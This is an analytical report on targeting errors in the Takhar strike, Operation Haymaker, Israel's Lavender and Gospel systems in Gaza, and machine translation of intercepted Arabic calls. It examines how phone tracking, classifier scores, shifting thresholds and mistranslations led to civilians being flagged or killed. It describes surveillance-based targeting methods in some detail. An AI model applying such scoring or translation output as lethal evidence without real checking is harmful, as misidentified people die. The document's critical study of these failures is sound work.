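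A detainee in US custody gave information that led the unit to his relative Muhammad Amin, whom it identified as the deputy governor. Analysts monitored mobile phones to map a cluster of Taliban and IMU contacts. Amin had been calling numbers in Kabul, and the analysts came to believe that someone had passed him the SIM card for one of those numbers. The person using that SIM card called himself Zabet Amanullah. The analysts took the name for Amin's new alias and tracked the phone until the strike.

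In Clark's account, Zabet Amanullah was a real man using his own name and his own phone, and nobody had passed on the SIM card. He had been a Taliban commander but laid down his arms in 2001. He later worked for human rights and survived three rounds of imprisonment and torture. In 2010 he was living openly in Kabul and went north to work on his nephew's campaign.

The calls had an innocent explanation. Takhar's governor told NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) that Amanullah was not an insurgent but had kept in contact with some current Taliban fighters. Amin later said that, about two days before the strike, Amanullah told him he was supporting Khorasani because he was determined to stop a rival candidate from winning a seat.

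Like the governor, President Hamid Karzai's chief of staff, Mohammed Daudzai, said the military had made a mistake. Clark said it was common knowledge that the two were very different men, and that any local official in Takhar could have confirmed it. The strongest evidence came from Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist at Harvard, who found Muhammad Amin alive in Pakistan in early 2011 and interviewed him. Amin carried identification in that name and matched the personal details the Americans had.

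Clark compared what Amin said about himself with biographical details from the Special Forces and with two other independent sources, according to the network's reply to ISAF, quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011). The sources described a known man from a recognised Takhar family, who had been deputy shadow governor at the time of the attack and was still an active commander.

### The military's answer

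Ten days after the strike, ISAF Joint Command published *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010), the findings of a review team that included representatives of the Afghan interior and defence ministries. In it, the team's leader, Brig. Gen. Luigi Scollo, said he was very confident that the target had been in the car and was dead. He called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate", though the team could not rule out civilian casualties. In the aircraft's video, the reviewers saw no campaign material on the outside of the car. Grey and Edge (2011), in *Kill/Capture*, a documentary for the US broadcaster PBS, found scraps of election posters at the scene.

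ISAF also cited the passengers' weapons. This is weak evidence, because the campaigners had reason to fear the Taliban, and police had escorted them for part of the journey.

Gen. David Petraeus, who commanded ISAF, was even firmer. In the interview transcript *General David Petraeus* (Bailey, 2011), he was asked how the military had reached its view and answered, "we didn't think; in this case, with respect, we knew". He cited days of continuous surveillance, confirmed by other forms of intelligence, and said the military had presented its evidence confidentially to some groups. In May 2011, after Clark's report appeared, NATO spokesman Lt. Col. John Dorrian told NPR that multiple sources confirmed the target's identity and that the military had tracked him for nearly six months.

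An unnamed official of Afghanistan's intelligence service also told The Long War Journal (2010), shortly after the attack, that Amin had died in it along with IMU members. But Semple later interviewed Amin in person. Clark's conclusion is much more likely unless the secret evidence is very strong.

### Why officers stayed certain

Suppose an analyst has two explanations for the phone. In the first, a Taliban official has acquired a new SIM card and an alias. In the second, a retired commander is using his own phone to talk to old comrades, among others. Under either explanation, the phone would be in touch with insurgents, and its user would call himself Zabet Amanullah and travel from Kabul to Takhar. Evidence favours one explanation only if it is more probable under that explanation than under the other, so six months of such observations would produce a thick file but could leave the analyst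 no closer to knowing which explanation is true.

Supporters of the alias theory could also answer most objections. If people knew the man as Amanullah, they could say the alias was working. US officials told Grey and Edge that he was leading a double life, which would explain why he appeared in public and campaigned for his nephew. Scollo treated the man's identity as settled and thought the campaign needed explaining, asking why an election official or candidate was travelling with "a known terrorist".

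According to Clark, the analysts never looked into Zabet Amanullah's biography. When she pressed the officers about him, they replied that they had not been tracking a name but "targeting the telephones", and that the technical evidence was irrefutable. That may well have been true of the telephones, but The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* pointed out that watching election coverage on national television would have shown them that a separate Amanullah existed.

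An unnamed US official claimed another kind of evidence, telling Grey and Edge that the target had been ordering attacks. Recordings of the man in the car giving such orders would be a serious reason to believe the American version. The military has not released any, and outsiders cannot tell whether the orders came from the phone in the convoy or from another one that Amin used.

The same official said that after the strike, insurgents were saying the Americans had killed their target. They may have been repeating the military's own announcement. Amin said he saw his name in the media after the attack and did not discuss it with anyone. Other insurgents would have heard the news of his death too, and if the military overheard them repeating it on the phone, that would not have been independent confirmation.

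Secrecy also made the conclusion harder to challenge. The military told NPR that it had iron-clad proof but could not publish it without endangering intelligence methods. The officers could hear Clark's evidence, but could not or would not show their own to anyone able to say that it described a different man.

Clark told Grey and Edge that she did not know whether the original error was in the names or the phone numbers. Early coverage in Columbia Journalism Review suggested that intelligence staff could easily have shortened "Amanullah" to "Amin". The officers' story of a transferred SIM card is more specific and explains more, but it is still their own account of their reasoning.

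### Operation Haymaker

The nine other men who died in Takhar were all civilians, according to Clark. In her report, she asked US military lawyers to clarify whether merely being close to someone on the military's target list, the Joint Prioritized Effects List, could change a person's presumed status from civilian to combatant. Leaked statistics from a later campaign suggest that the military often made this change in its records.

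Operation Haymaker was a campaign to hunt individual members of the Taliban, al-Qaeda and local armed groups in the northeastern provinces of Kunar and Nuristan. *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, part of The Intercept's October 2015 series "The Drone Papers", published figures for January 2012 to February 2013 from the unnamed source's classified slides. Over those fourteen months, airstrikes produced at most 35 jackpots, while the military recorded more than 200 people as "enemy killed in action" (EKIA).

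A more detailed table covers five months in 2012.

| | Airstrikes | Ground raids |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 19 | 13 |
| People killed | 155 | 2 |
| People captured | – | 61 |
| "Success rate" (jackpots divided by missions) | 70% | 48% |

The often-quoted finding that nearly 90% of the dead were not the intended targets comes from these five months. It is unclear from the slides whether the 155 include the 19 jackpots, but the finding holds either way. The share is 88% (136 of 155) if they are included and 89% (155 of 174) if they are not. ProPublica's *What You Need to Know About the Latest Drone Revelations* attributes the 35 targets and roughly 200 deaths to the five-month period, but those figures cover the full fourteen months, for which the share is slightly lower, about 82% to 85%.

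The 90% mostly reflects how many people were near the target when the missile arrived, rather than how often US forces mistook one person for another. The source said that every mission set out to find one person, and about six people died per airstrike. If all 27 airstrikes had killed the right man and the total had still been 155, 83% of the dead would not have been the target. The success rate is closer to a measure of misidentification, and it implies that about eight of the 27 airstrikes did not kill their target. Even this depends on the military being right about who was dead, and by ISAF's account the Takhar strike was a success.

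Someone who was not the intended target was not necessarily a civilian. A man travelling with a Taliban commander may be his bodyguard, his driver or his nephew, and the slides contain little information about which. The reporters on the series also told ProPublica that it was not clear who the others were.

The military's own label is no more informative. The source said that the dead stayed labeled EKIA (enemy killed in action) unless evidence emerged that they were not males of military age, or were not "unlawful enemy combatants". Someone would have had to collect that evidence in remote valleys, about people whose names the military often did not know. Without it, the military counted the dead as enemies by default. If it had instead counted every unidentified person as a civilian, the same strikes would have produced a very different statistic, based on no more knowledge.

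The labelling rule also affects official claims about precision. In 2011, according to Grey and Edge, the military maintained that fewer than 1% of its kill-or-capture operations harmed civilians. Leaked statistics for one special operations task force look consistent with this. They list 14 civilian casualty "events" in more than 2,000 missions between September 2011 and September 2012, or at most 0.7%. The source, who had read after-action reports, called that number highly suspect and said the true one was much higher. His claim cannot be checked from the slides, but the labelling rule would produce a low civilian count whether or not the strikes were careful.

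Some evidence from outside the leak comes from Larry Lewis, a former researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, partly from classified material. He found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft, and that raids did less harm than either. He attributed the drone strikes' higher rate partly to the narrow view through a drone's camera.

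Raids also captured many people who were not targets, 48 of 61 in those five months, but soldiers could question prisoners and release them. Grey and Edge filmed troops in Khost province who raided the wrong compound and detained a tribal elder. He was furious, and he went home without charge a few hours later.

### What the other sources could confirm

US Special Operations Command in Afghanistan declined to comment on Haymaker because the campaign was still classified. Officials generally maintained, as Dorrian and Petraeus had about the Takhar strike, that strikes rested on several kinds of intelligence. John Nagl, a retired officer who advised the Pentagon, told Grey and Edge that the military had become far better at combining human sources with signals intelligence.

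The Haymaker slides partly support this. In Waygal district, US agencies had many informants, some of whom could trigger an operation, and only a third of the active targets had phones the agencies could use to find them. Clark found much less human intelligence behind the Takhar strike.

One set of documents shows how signals intelligence and drone video were combined in a strike. An October 2012 request for permission to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander in Kunar, listed confidence as between nine and ten out of ten. The strike would require a match with signals intelligence, a continuous video lock, visual identification within 24 hours and a low probability of harm to others. Within a week, analysts picked up signals from a compound where Munib was known to sleep. A drone filmed a man in a robe and white cap, and analysts "correlated" his image with the signals. The drone's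 crew watched him walk up a ridge with two others and return, then killed him when he came out again.

The video was a safeguard against hitting an empty house or a crowd, but it was a weaker check on identity. The crew used the phone signals to decide where to point the camera, which then showed that a man was there. Knowing that Munib slept at the compound helped, but the images showed five men of military age there. Unless someone who knew Munib's face or walk recognised him in the video, the identification still depended mostly on the phone.

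The strike report listed one enemy killed and the jackpot as pending. Five days later, NATO announced that an Afghan and coalition force had killed Munib in an operation the day before. Either the announcement disguised the earlier drone strike, or Munib was still alive after it and the man in the white cap was someone else.

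## Lavender: scoring the population of Gaza

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to score almost the whole population of Gaza, and bombed people whose scores were high enough. US forces in Afghanistan, by contrast, usually began with one wanted man and looked for his phone. The Israeli officers said the army used Lavender most heavily in the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023.

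Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six of these officers, who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an independent Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is a copy of the resulting article. +972 also shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so much of the later coverage rests on the same six people. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said, and no independent audit of the system is public.

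### From a score to a target

In earlier wars, the officers said, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes. Before each strike, intelligence staff had to establish that the man was a commander, find his house and learn when he was in it. After 7 October the army treated every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target who could be bombed at home. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who most of them were.

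Lavender was meant to find militants through mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The officers did not fully list its inputs. Sariel's 2021 book recommends giving a similar "target machine" photographs, phone data, phone contacts, social media connections and battlefield information. Lavender learns the features of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looks for the same features in everyone else. It then rates nearly every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant.

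A model of this kind can rank people correctly without producing true probabilities, so a rating of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of membership. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with as little as 80% confidence that a target was legitimate. Even if that percentage were accurate, a person at the cut-off would have a one-in-five chance of being the wrong target, and people with higher scores would have a lower chance.

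The threshold also changed, according to one of the six, a senior officer whom +972 called B. He said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more. He said the system flagged 37,000 people at its peak, but that the total changed all the time, depending on where the army "set the bar". The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, presents the peak figure as a minimum, citing "at least 37,000" in the first six weeks.

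Nobody has published the number of flagged people whom the army bombed, and the officers disagree about when the bombing happened. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, and added everyone on them to its tracking systems some weeks after that. If E. is right, the scores of many of the 37,000 never led to an attack on them.

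The demand for targets apparently came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (Libertarian Institute, 2025) summarizes a March 2025 report by the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea. According to Barnea, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told Netanyahu on 9 October 2023 that the army was bombing 1,500 targets a day, and Netanyahu banged on the table and asked why it was not 5,000. When he heard that the army lacked the intelligence for so many strikes, he said he was not interested in targets and told the army to take down houses.

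*Automating Civilian Harm*, a June 2026 paper by the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, concludes that the army's use of Lavender systematically violated the law of war. Rehak argues that if officers lowered the threshold whenever they had aircraft and ammunition to spare, it never measured how much evidence justified a strike. If B.'s account is accurate, this argument holds, because running out of other targets does not strengthen the evidence against a man just below the threshold. But the paper takes its facts from journalists' investigations, including +972's, so it does not confirm B.'s account.

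### Gospel and Where's Daddy

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) flags buildings and other structures as targets. According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch, these include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts describe power targets as civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Less is known about how Gospel works than about Lavender, but Human Rights Watch thinks it probably learns from labelled examples in a similar way.

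+972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, takes its title from a former intelligence officer's description of what Gospel made possible. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 in a single day during the fighting of May 2021. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that his figures compare how quickly targets were nominated and do not show an equal rise in strikes.

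A family's home can become a target through either tool. Gospel can recommend the building as a target, or Lavender can flag a man who lives there. Other software then links the man to the house, which the officers said was easy because the army could associate everyone in Gaza with a home.

Where's Daddy then tracks his phone and alerts a targeting officer when it enters the house. One officer described loading hundreds of names and waiting "to see who you can kill". Another said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

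An alert gives a phone's location at one moment, and the bomb falls later, after an officer has marked the house, someone has estimated the civilian deaths, and an aircraft has become available. Some of the six told +972 that this could take hours. A man might be home in the evening and then sleep elsewhere, for example underground. Sometimes officers checked his location again, and sometimes they assumed he was still at home because he had been there a few hours earlier. Three of the six knew of a case in which the army bombed a family's house and later learned that the target was not inside.

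The risk grows with the wait. If one in ten of the men still at home left each hour and did not return that night, only 59% would be there after five hours. A second check would help with these cases, but not with a man who goes out and leaves his phone behind. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that a soldier interviewed in the 2026 documentary *NAZA* described such a strike. He remembered a photograph of the target smiling on a balcony with his two young daughters. The target had gone out without his phone when the army bombed the apartment, and the soldier said both girls died.

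### What the 10% figure measures

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The staff judged that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists. Ynet, an Israeli news site, gives the same account, but relies on The Guardian's report.

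The remaining 10% is a false discovery rate. Applied to the list at its peak of 37,000 people, it gives about 3,700 wrong flags. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a summary by Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber of an investigation that +972 published in late November 2026, gives the same number. It is 10% of 37,000 rather than a count of actual mistakes, and the staff had checked only a few hundred names.

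The false positive rate, the share of non-members whom the system flags, is far lower. If 33,300 of the flags were right, about 2.27 million people in Gaza were not members (ignoring any members whom Lavender missed). The 3,700 people wrongly flagged are about 0.16% of these non-members, or one in 600.

Including women and children when calculating the rate of wrong flags makes the system look much better at telling members from non-members than it was, because they were rarely plausible targets. If a quarter of the population were adult men, wrong flags would have fallen on about 0.7% of the men who were not members, or one in 150.

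In a sample of 300 with 30 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval around the 10% error rate runs from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on the full list. The definition of a mistake could change the rate much more. According to the officers, the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", which was also Gaza's government and employed its police and civil servants. B. described the 10% as people who were not in the military wing. A policeman could therefore count as correctly identified under the first definition but as a mistake under the second.

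The table shows what would follow if the checkers had counted some civilian employees as correct. The shares in the first column are assumptions, because no source gives the real share.

| Share of "correct" flags who were civilian employees | Flagged people outside the armed groups | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 10% |
| One in ten | 7,030 | 19% |
| One in five | 10,360 | 28% |

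A later +972 Magazine article said the system erred in about 10% of cases "even by its own lax criteria". One of the officers called the definition of an operative "a vague boundary", and asked whether it includes a man who helps Hamas without a salary or one who has left the group.

A moving threshold makes the 90% figure even less reliable, because people added at a lower score are more likely to be mistakes. Suppose the strictest list had 20,000 names, of which 5% were wrong, and the army then extended it to 37,000, of which 10% were wrong. The first list would contain 1,000 mistakes and the second 3,700, so 2,700 of the 17,000 people added, or 16%, would be there by mistake. An officer who relied on the 90% figure would therefore have been too confident about the people he added on days when he had few targets.

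The sample does not show what share of militants Lavender failed to flag. The officers have not said what evidence the staff used, and it may have been the same call records the software had. No comparable figure exists for the older manual method, so we cannot tell whether Lavender was worse than the analysts it replaced. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think-tank, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

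### Civil defence workers, relatives and borrowed phones

One source who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said it gave the software data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He also objected to the effect this would have on other people. Civil defence crews do rescue work, and their members are likely to be in touch with the police and each other at all hours. A model trained to treat this pattern as a sign of membership will also flag other civilians who share it.

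B. described a similar effect when the army defined an operative more broadly. The machine began to produce "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", he said. He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them because, although they helped the Hamas government, they did not really endanger soldiers.

Other people entered the list because they resembled a militant in ways that had little to do with fighting. The officers mentioned militants' relatives, residents with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a device that an operative had once owned. A militant's brother is especially easy to misidentify because he calls the same relatives, may live in the same building, and may use the militant's old phone.

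B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. These errors may be in addition to the 10%, because staff checking the sample would have marked such cases correct if they only asked whether the named man belonged to Hamas. American analysts in Takhar attached the wrong name to a phone after months of surveillance. Phones changed hands much faster in Gaza, where people were fleeing and losing contact with their families.

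### Twenty seconds

The officers said that once the army had accepted the 90% result, they no longer had to ask why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only check on the identification was whether the target was male, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day.

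The check apparently consisted of listening to a voice, since B. remarked that it does not take long to tell a man's from a woman's. It could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. described as a common error. It also could not identify a male civil defence worker who had been given a high score because of his own phone.

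At 20 seconds each, one person could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Spending an hour on each name would take the same person more than 18 working years. Experiments are needed to find out how long a useful review takes, but checking only that a target was male was clearly not designed to establish whether he was a militant.

B. was describing his own practice during one stage of the war when he gave the figure of 20 seconds, but later reports have made it sound more official. TRT Haber's summary presents it as the army's average, and The National presents it as a formal "20-second decision review". Other officers did confirm that the protocol was to check only that the target was male.

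The military's full reply, in AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), contradicts the officers on nearly every point. It says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definition. In a June 2024 statement quoted by GreatReporter, the military added that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

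The two accounts are partly compatible. The military's statements mostly describe a rule that requires independent checks, while the officers describe what they did. An army can have such a rule and, under pressure, stop applying it to junior suspects. None of the six officers claimed that Lavender ordered strikes on its own, but they said that people were told to treat its output as if it were an order.

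The military also denies using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 lecture in which its own officer, Col. Yoav, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that had found missile squad commanders in 2021. Either the army stopped using such a tool before the war, which it has not claimed, or its denial depends on a narrow meaning of "identifies". On this point the officers' account is more credible than the military's.

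### How many civilians a strike could kill

Even when Lavender correctly identified a man as a militant, a strike on his home usually killed other people. The officers said the army limited how many civilians it was willing to kill for each junior militant. One put the limit at up to 20 and another at up to 15. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, then five, which the army later raised because it made it difficult to bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The officers said the army several times approved killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander.

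By comparison, Gen. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the US-led campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the American figure was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

*NAZA*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, takes its title from the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. In the documentary, 24 Israeli military insiders give interviews, and one says that "twenty NAZA became the benchmark" for lower-ranking members of Hamas. The film partly repeats the Lavender investigation's evidence, since Abraham also wrote that investigation, and the German newspaper taz's *„+972 Mag“ aus Israel-Palästina* describes the film as based on +972's earlier revelations. But the film-makers also say they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems.

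The military acknowledges that commanders used numerical thresholds. It says the thresholds determined how senior an officer had to be to approve a strike, and that this officer still had to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. GreatReporter describes a separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews, which found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve an attack on low-ranking fighters even if it risked killing up to 20 civilians.

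Both sides agree that there were numerical limits on civilian deaths, and several accounts mention 20. They disagree about how the approving officer handled a proposal below the limit. One of the six, A., said people could be bombed with 20 civilians "even without special permission" and that in practice proportionality did not exist. The military says it assessed every strike individually. It also denies the most extreme claim in *NAZA*, that commanders once approved risking 500 civilian deaths for a single target. That claim comes from one participant, and the film does not establish that such a strike took place.

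A limit of 20 works only if the estimate of how many people are in the house is accurate. Officers told +972 that in earlier wars, staff took time to establish this number. In this war, software took the number of residents from before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten was counted as five. But families tend to leave or stay together, so the true number was more likely to be ten or none, or 25 if relatives had moved in. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

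Human Rights Watch found data that fits this description in the source code of an Israeli military website, where the army had apparently published it by mistake. The population figures for Gaza's 620 blocks matched a census about ten years old. The organisation could not definitively confirm what the army used them for.

Unguided bombs made such mistakes more harmful. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save expensive munitions, and that a strike usually destroyed the whole house. The military replied that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that its aircraft can drop the others accurately. Hitting the right house accurately protects people in neighbouring houses more than it protects children living with the target.

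### Marked from Facebook

In October 2026, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published testimony that its reporter Yaniv Kubovich had gathered from former intelligence personnel. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, an English-language account of the article, quotes a veteran called "A". It is unclear whether he is the A. in the +972 investigation. He said reservists in the army's Targeting Directorate who had never served in intelligence looked for "the small fry". Anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook or identified himself as Hamas, he said, "was marked as a target".

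The veteran describes people searching social media by hand and does not mention Lavender or any other software. His account suggests that the looser standard was not confined to the algorithm. He added that some of those marked were Hamas members, and that some of these members were fighters, which implies that others were neither. People may put a flag on their profile because they support a political movement, are loyal to an employer or are grieving for a dead cousin, and a boy may do so because he thinks it looks brave.

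The testimony leaves out how many people the directorate marked in this way, whether anyone checked them afterwards, and how many the army attacked. No source says that these names went into the data used to train or update Lavender, but if they did, the software would have learned from people whose only confirmed link to Hamas was a picture.

Haaretz's testimony is useful partly because it comes from a different newspaper and reporter. Another veteran, "D", who served in a cell that coordinated air strikes, said the army was hitting "even the lowest of the low", including Hamas drivers. This supports the earlier claim that the army stopped reserving such strikes for commanders, but it doesn't independently support the 10% figure.

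### The argument from time

Some of the people who used Lavender defend it. One officer said the army should spend an analyst's time only on senior commanders. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said, and that meant accepting the machine's margin of error, including civilian deaths and attacks on the wrong person. B., who was critical in other respects, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", because everyone there had lost people on 7 October and the machine "did it coldly".

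Amy Neustein gave a fuller version in an opinion piece for Israel National News, which Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises in Arabic. She argues that Israel had more than 240 hostages to recover, was watching several other fronts, and faced American and European pressure to finish quickly, whereas US intelligence had almost two decades to study its targets in Afghanistan. Without automation, she suggests, the army might have used cruder methods of attack. She adds that human analysts also have biases and make mistakes.

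Much of the shortage of time came from the decision to target tens of thousands of low-ranking people at once. The army did have a large volume of data, and the first days were urgent because militants were still fighting inside Israel. But the urgency was greatest for people who were attacking soldiers or holding hostages. Strikes on junior members asleep at home could usually wait. E. said the army ended these strikes because it wanted to keep bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah, which suggests that they weren't urgent.

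Neustein's comparison with Afghanistan also assumes that extra time makes targeting accurate. The Takhar strike followed nearly six months of surveillance and still very probably killed the wrong man. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the identification is wrong. According to the officers, the army had told its staff that they did not need to look for such evidence.

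### The leaked casualty database

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported on an internal Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up about 83% of the dead, or about five for every listed member. GreatReporter notes that the database could omit fighters Israel had not identified and people who fought outside these two groups, so the real civilian share may be lower. Israel rejected the published figures.

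The 83% is the civilian share of deaths, though it is sometimes compared with Lavender's 10% as if it were the true error rate. A. described a typical strike as one Hamas member and ten civilians in the same house. If strikes like that killed everyone inside, 91% of the dead would be civilians even if the classifier never made a mistake. The database also covers 19 months of war and deaths from every kind of attack, while the officers described the automatic use of Lavender's lists only early in the war.

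The database may not even be an accurate record of who was a militant. According to TRT Haber's summary, +972's investigation of November 2026 found that when a strike killed someone the algorithm had flagged, the army recorded that person as a "terrorist", so there was no way to audit the system's mistakes. If those records fed the database, some of the 8,900 could be civil defence workers, brothers or men with borrowed phones. According to the same summary, by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes.

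## Machine translation and language models on intercepted Arabic

Israeli intelligence records far more Arabic speech than its Arabic speakers can listen to, so software transcribes the calls and translates them into Hebrew for officers who may not know Arabic. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Lavender's ratings draw partly on intercepted calls, so a misread conversation can also raise a person's score.

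The evidence about mistakes in this process comes mainly from anonymous Israeli officers. Microsoft, whose cloud service the army used, has confirmed some facts about storage but has never examined what the army stored.

### From a recording to a line in a file

Speech-recognition software first transcribes a call into Arabic text. When the line is poor or two people talk at once, it outputs the words it calculates are most likely. It can also produce words nobody spoke. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, sometimes makes up text, including violent rhetoric. The Associated Press reviewed internal Microsoft data showing that the Israeli military heavily used transcription and translation tools and OpenAI models. The data did not identify the models, so it is unclear whether Whisper was among them.

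Translation software then turns the Arabic into Hebrew. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, so one spelling can stand for several words. The program has to choose a meaning from the context, and a reader of the Hebrew sees only that meaning.

Once the calls are text, officers can search them. One officer described using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to find conversations between two people within a 50-page document. It could also find passages in which people gave each other directions, and he could compare these with the army's systems to pinpoint a location. Other programs classify or summarise what they find.

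Suppose a man tells his cousin that the payment will arrive on Thursday, and the software translates "payment" as the name of a weapon part. A search for weapons finds the call, a summary describes the two men as arranging a delivery of arms, and an officer attaches the summary to both their files. The search and the summary worked correctly, but the translation they used was wrong. Each file also contains the time of the call and the names and numbers of the people on it. These details may all be accurate, which may make the false sentence look more reliable.

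To find the mistake, someone has to go back to the Arabic text, or to the recording if the transcript itself is wrong. The Associated Press noted that listening to the original audio, or even opening the translated transcript, takes an extra step.

### A payment and a list of exam candidates

The Associated Press published two detailed examples in February 2025, both from the same unnamed intelligence officer.

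In the first case, the Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade can also mean "payment". The software chose the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation did not notice at first. The officer said he caught the error only because he happened to be there, and that the army could otherwise have added people who were talking about payments to its target lists.

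The military requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, or any intelligence used in identifying a target. In this case somebody did check, but the check failed. A mistranslated ambiguous word is particularly easy to miss because the translation is a possible one, so a checker who compares the two texts word by word will find nothing wrong. The checker has to ask whether the rest of the conversation makes sense as a discussion of weapons. The mistake could also recur, because software, unlike a tired translator who gets a word wrong once, tends to make the same choice whenever the surrounding words are similar.

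In the second example, several people's profiles had an Excel spreadsheet attached, with the Arabic title "finals". It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 pupils in one area of Gaza, and the officer said it was the only incriminating evidence in those people's files. He caught this mistake too, and said the army could otherwise have wrongly flagged them. He did not explain why the system had treated the spreadsheet as suspicious. Translation may not have been the cause, since software can mistake a list of a thousand names for a membership roll. Anyone who read Arabic could have opened the file and seen that it was an exam list.

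Both were near misses, according to the officer. He said more generally that he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but the article does not connect any death to such a mistake. It is unclear whether the faulty translation came from a commercial product or one of the army's own tools. The military declined to answer detailed questions about its use of American companies' AI products, but said its tools make intelligence more accurate.

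Mistakes that nobody caught would be much harder to trace. In November 2023, an Israeli airstrike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, and that the error could have happened at any point, from faulty earlier information to hitting the wrong vehicle. The military denied using AI during the strike but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target. Nothing suggests that a mistranslation was to blame, but the family would have had no way to find out if one had been.

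In 2017, a Palestinian man posted a photograph of himself with a bulldozer on Facebook and wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, police suspected him of planning an attack with the bulldozer, arrested him and questioned him for several hours before they realised their mistake. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Because the post was public, the man could point to what he had written, but someone whose private call the army has mistranslated may never learn which sentence counted against him.

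### Measuring errors in spoken Arabic

Engineers usually measure transcription by its word error rate. They compare the software's text with a careful human transcript and calculate

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words replaced by a wrong one, *D* the number left out, *I* the number added, and *N* the number of words actually spoken. If one word in ten is wrong and mistakes fall independently, a five-word phrase comes out entirely right about 59% of the time. If one in five is wrong, the figure is 33%. Many mistakes are harmless, however, and real ones tend to cluster in the stretches that are hardest to hear.

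The officers' accounts do not include a word error rate for the Israeli tools. A rate from a published test of dialectal Arabic would be only a rough guide to intercepted calls, particularly if the test used clear recordings. Callers in Gaza may be outdoors on a bad connection, and a result for Egyptian speech may not apply to their dialect. People who suspect someone is listening may also speak indirectly.

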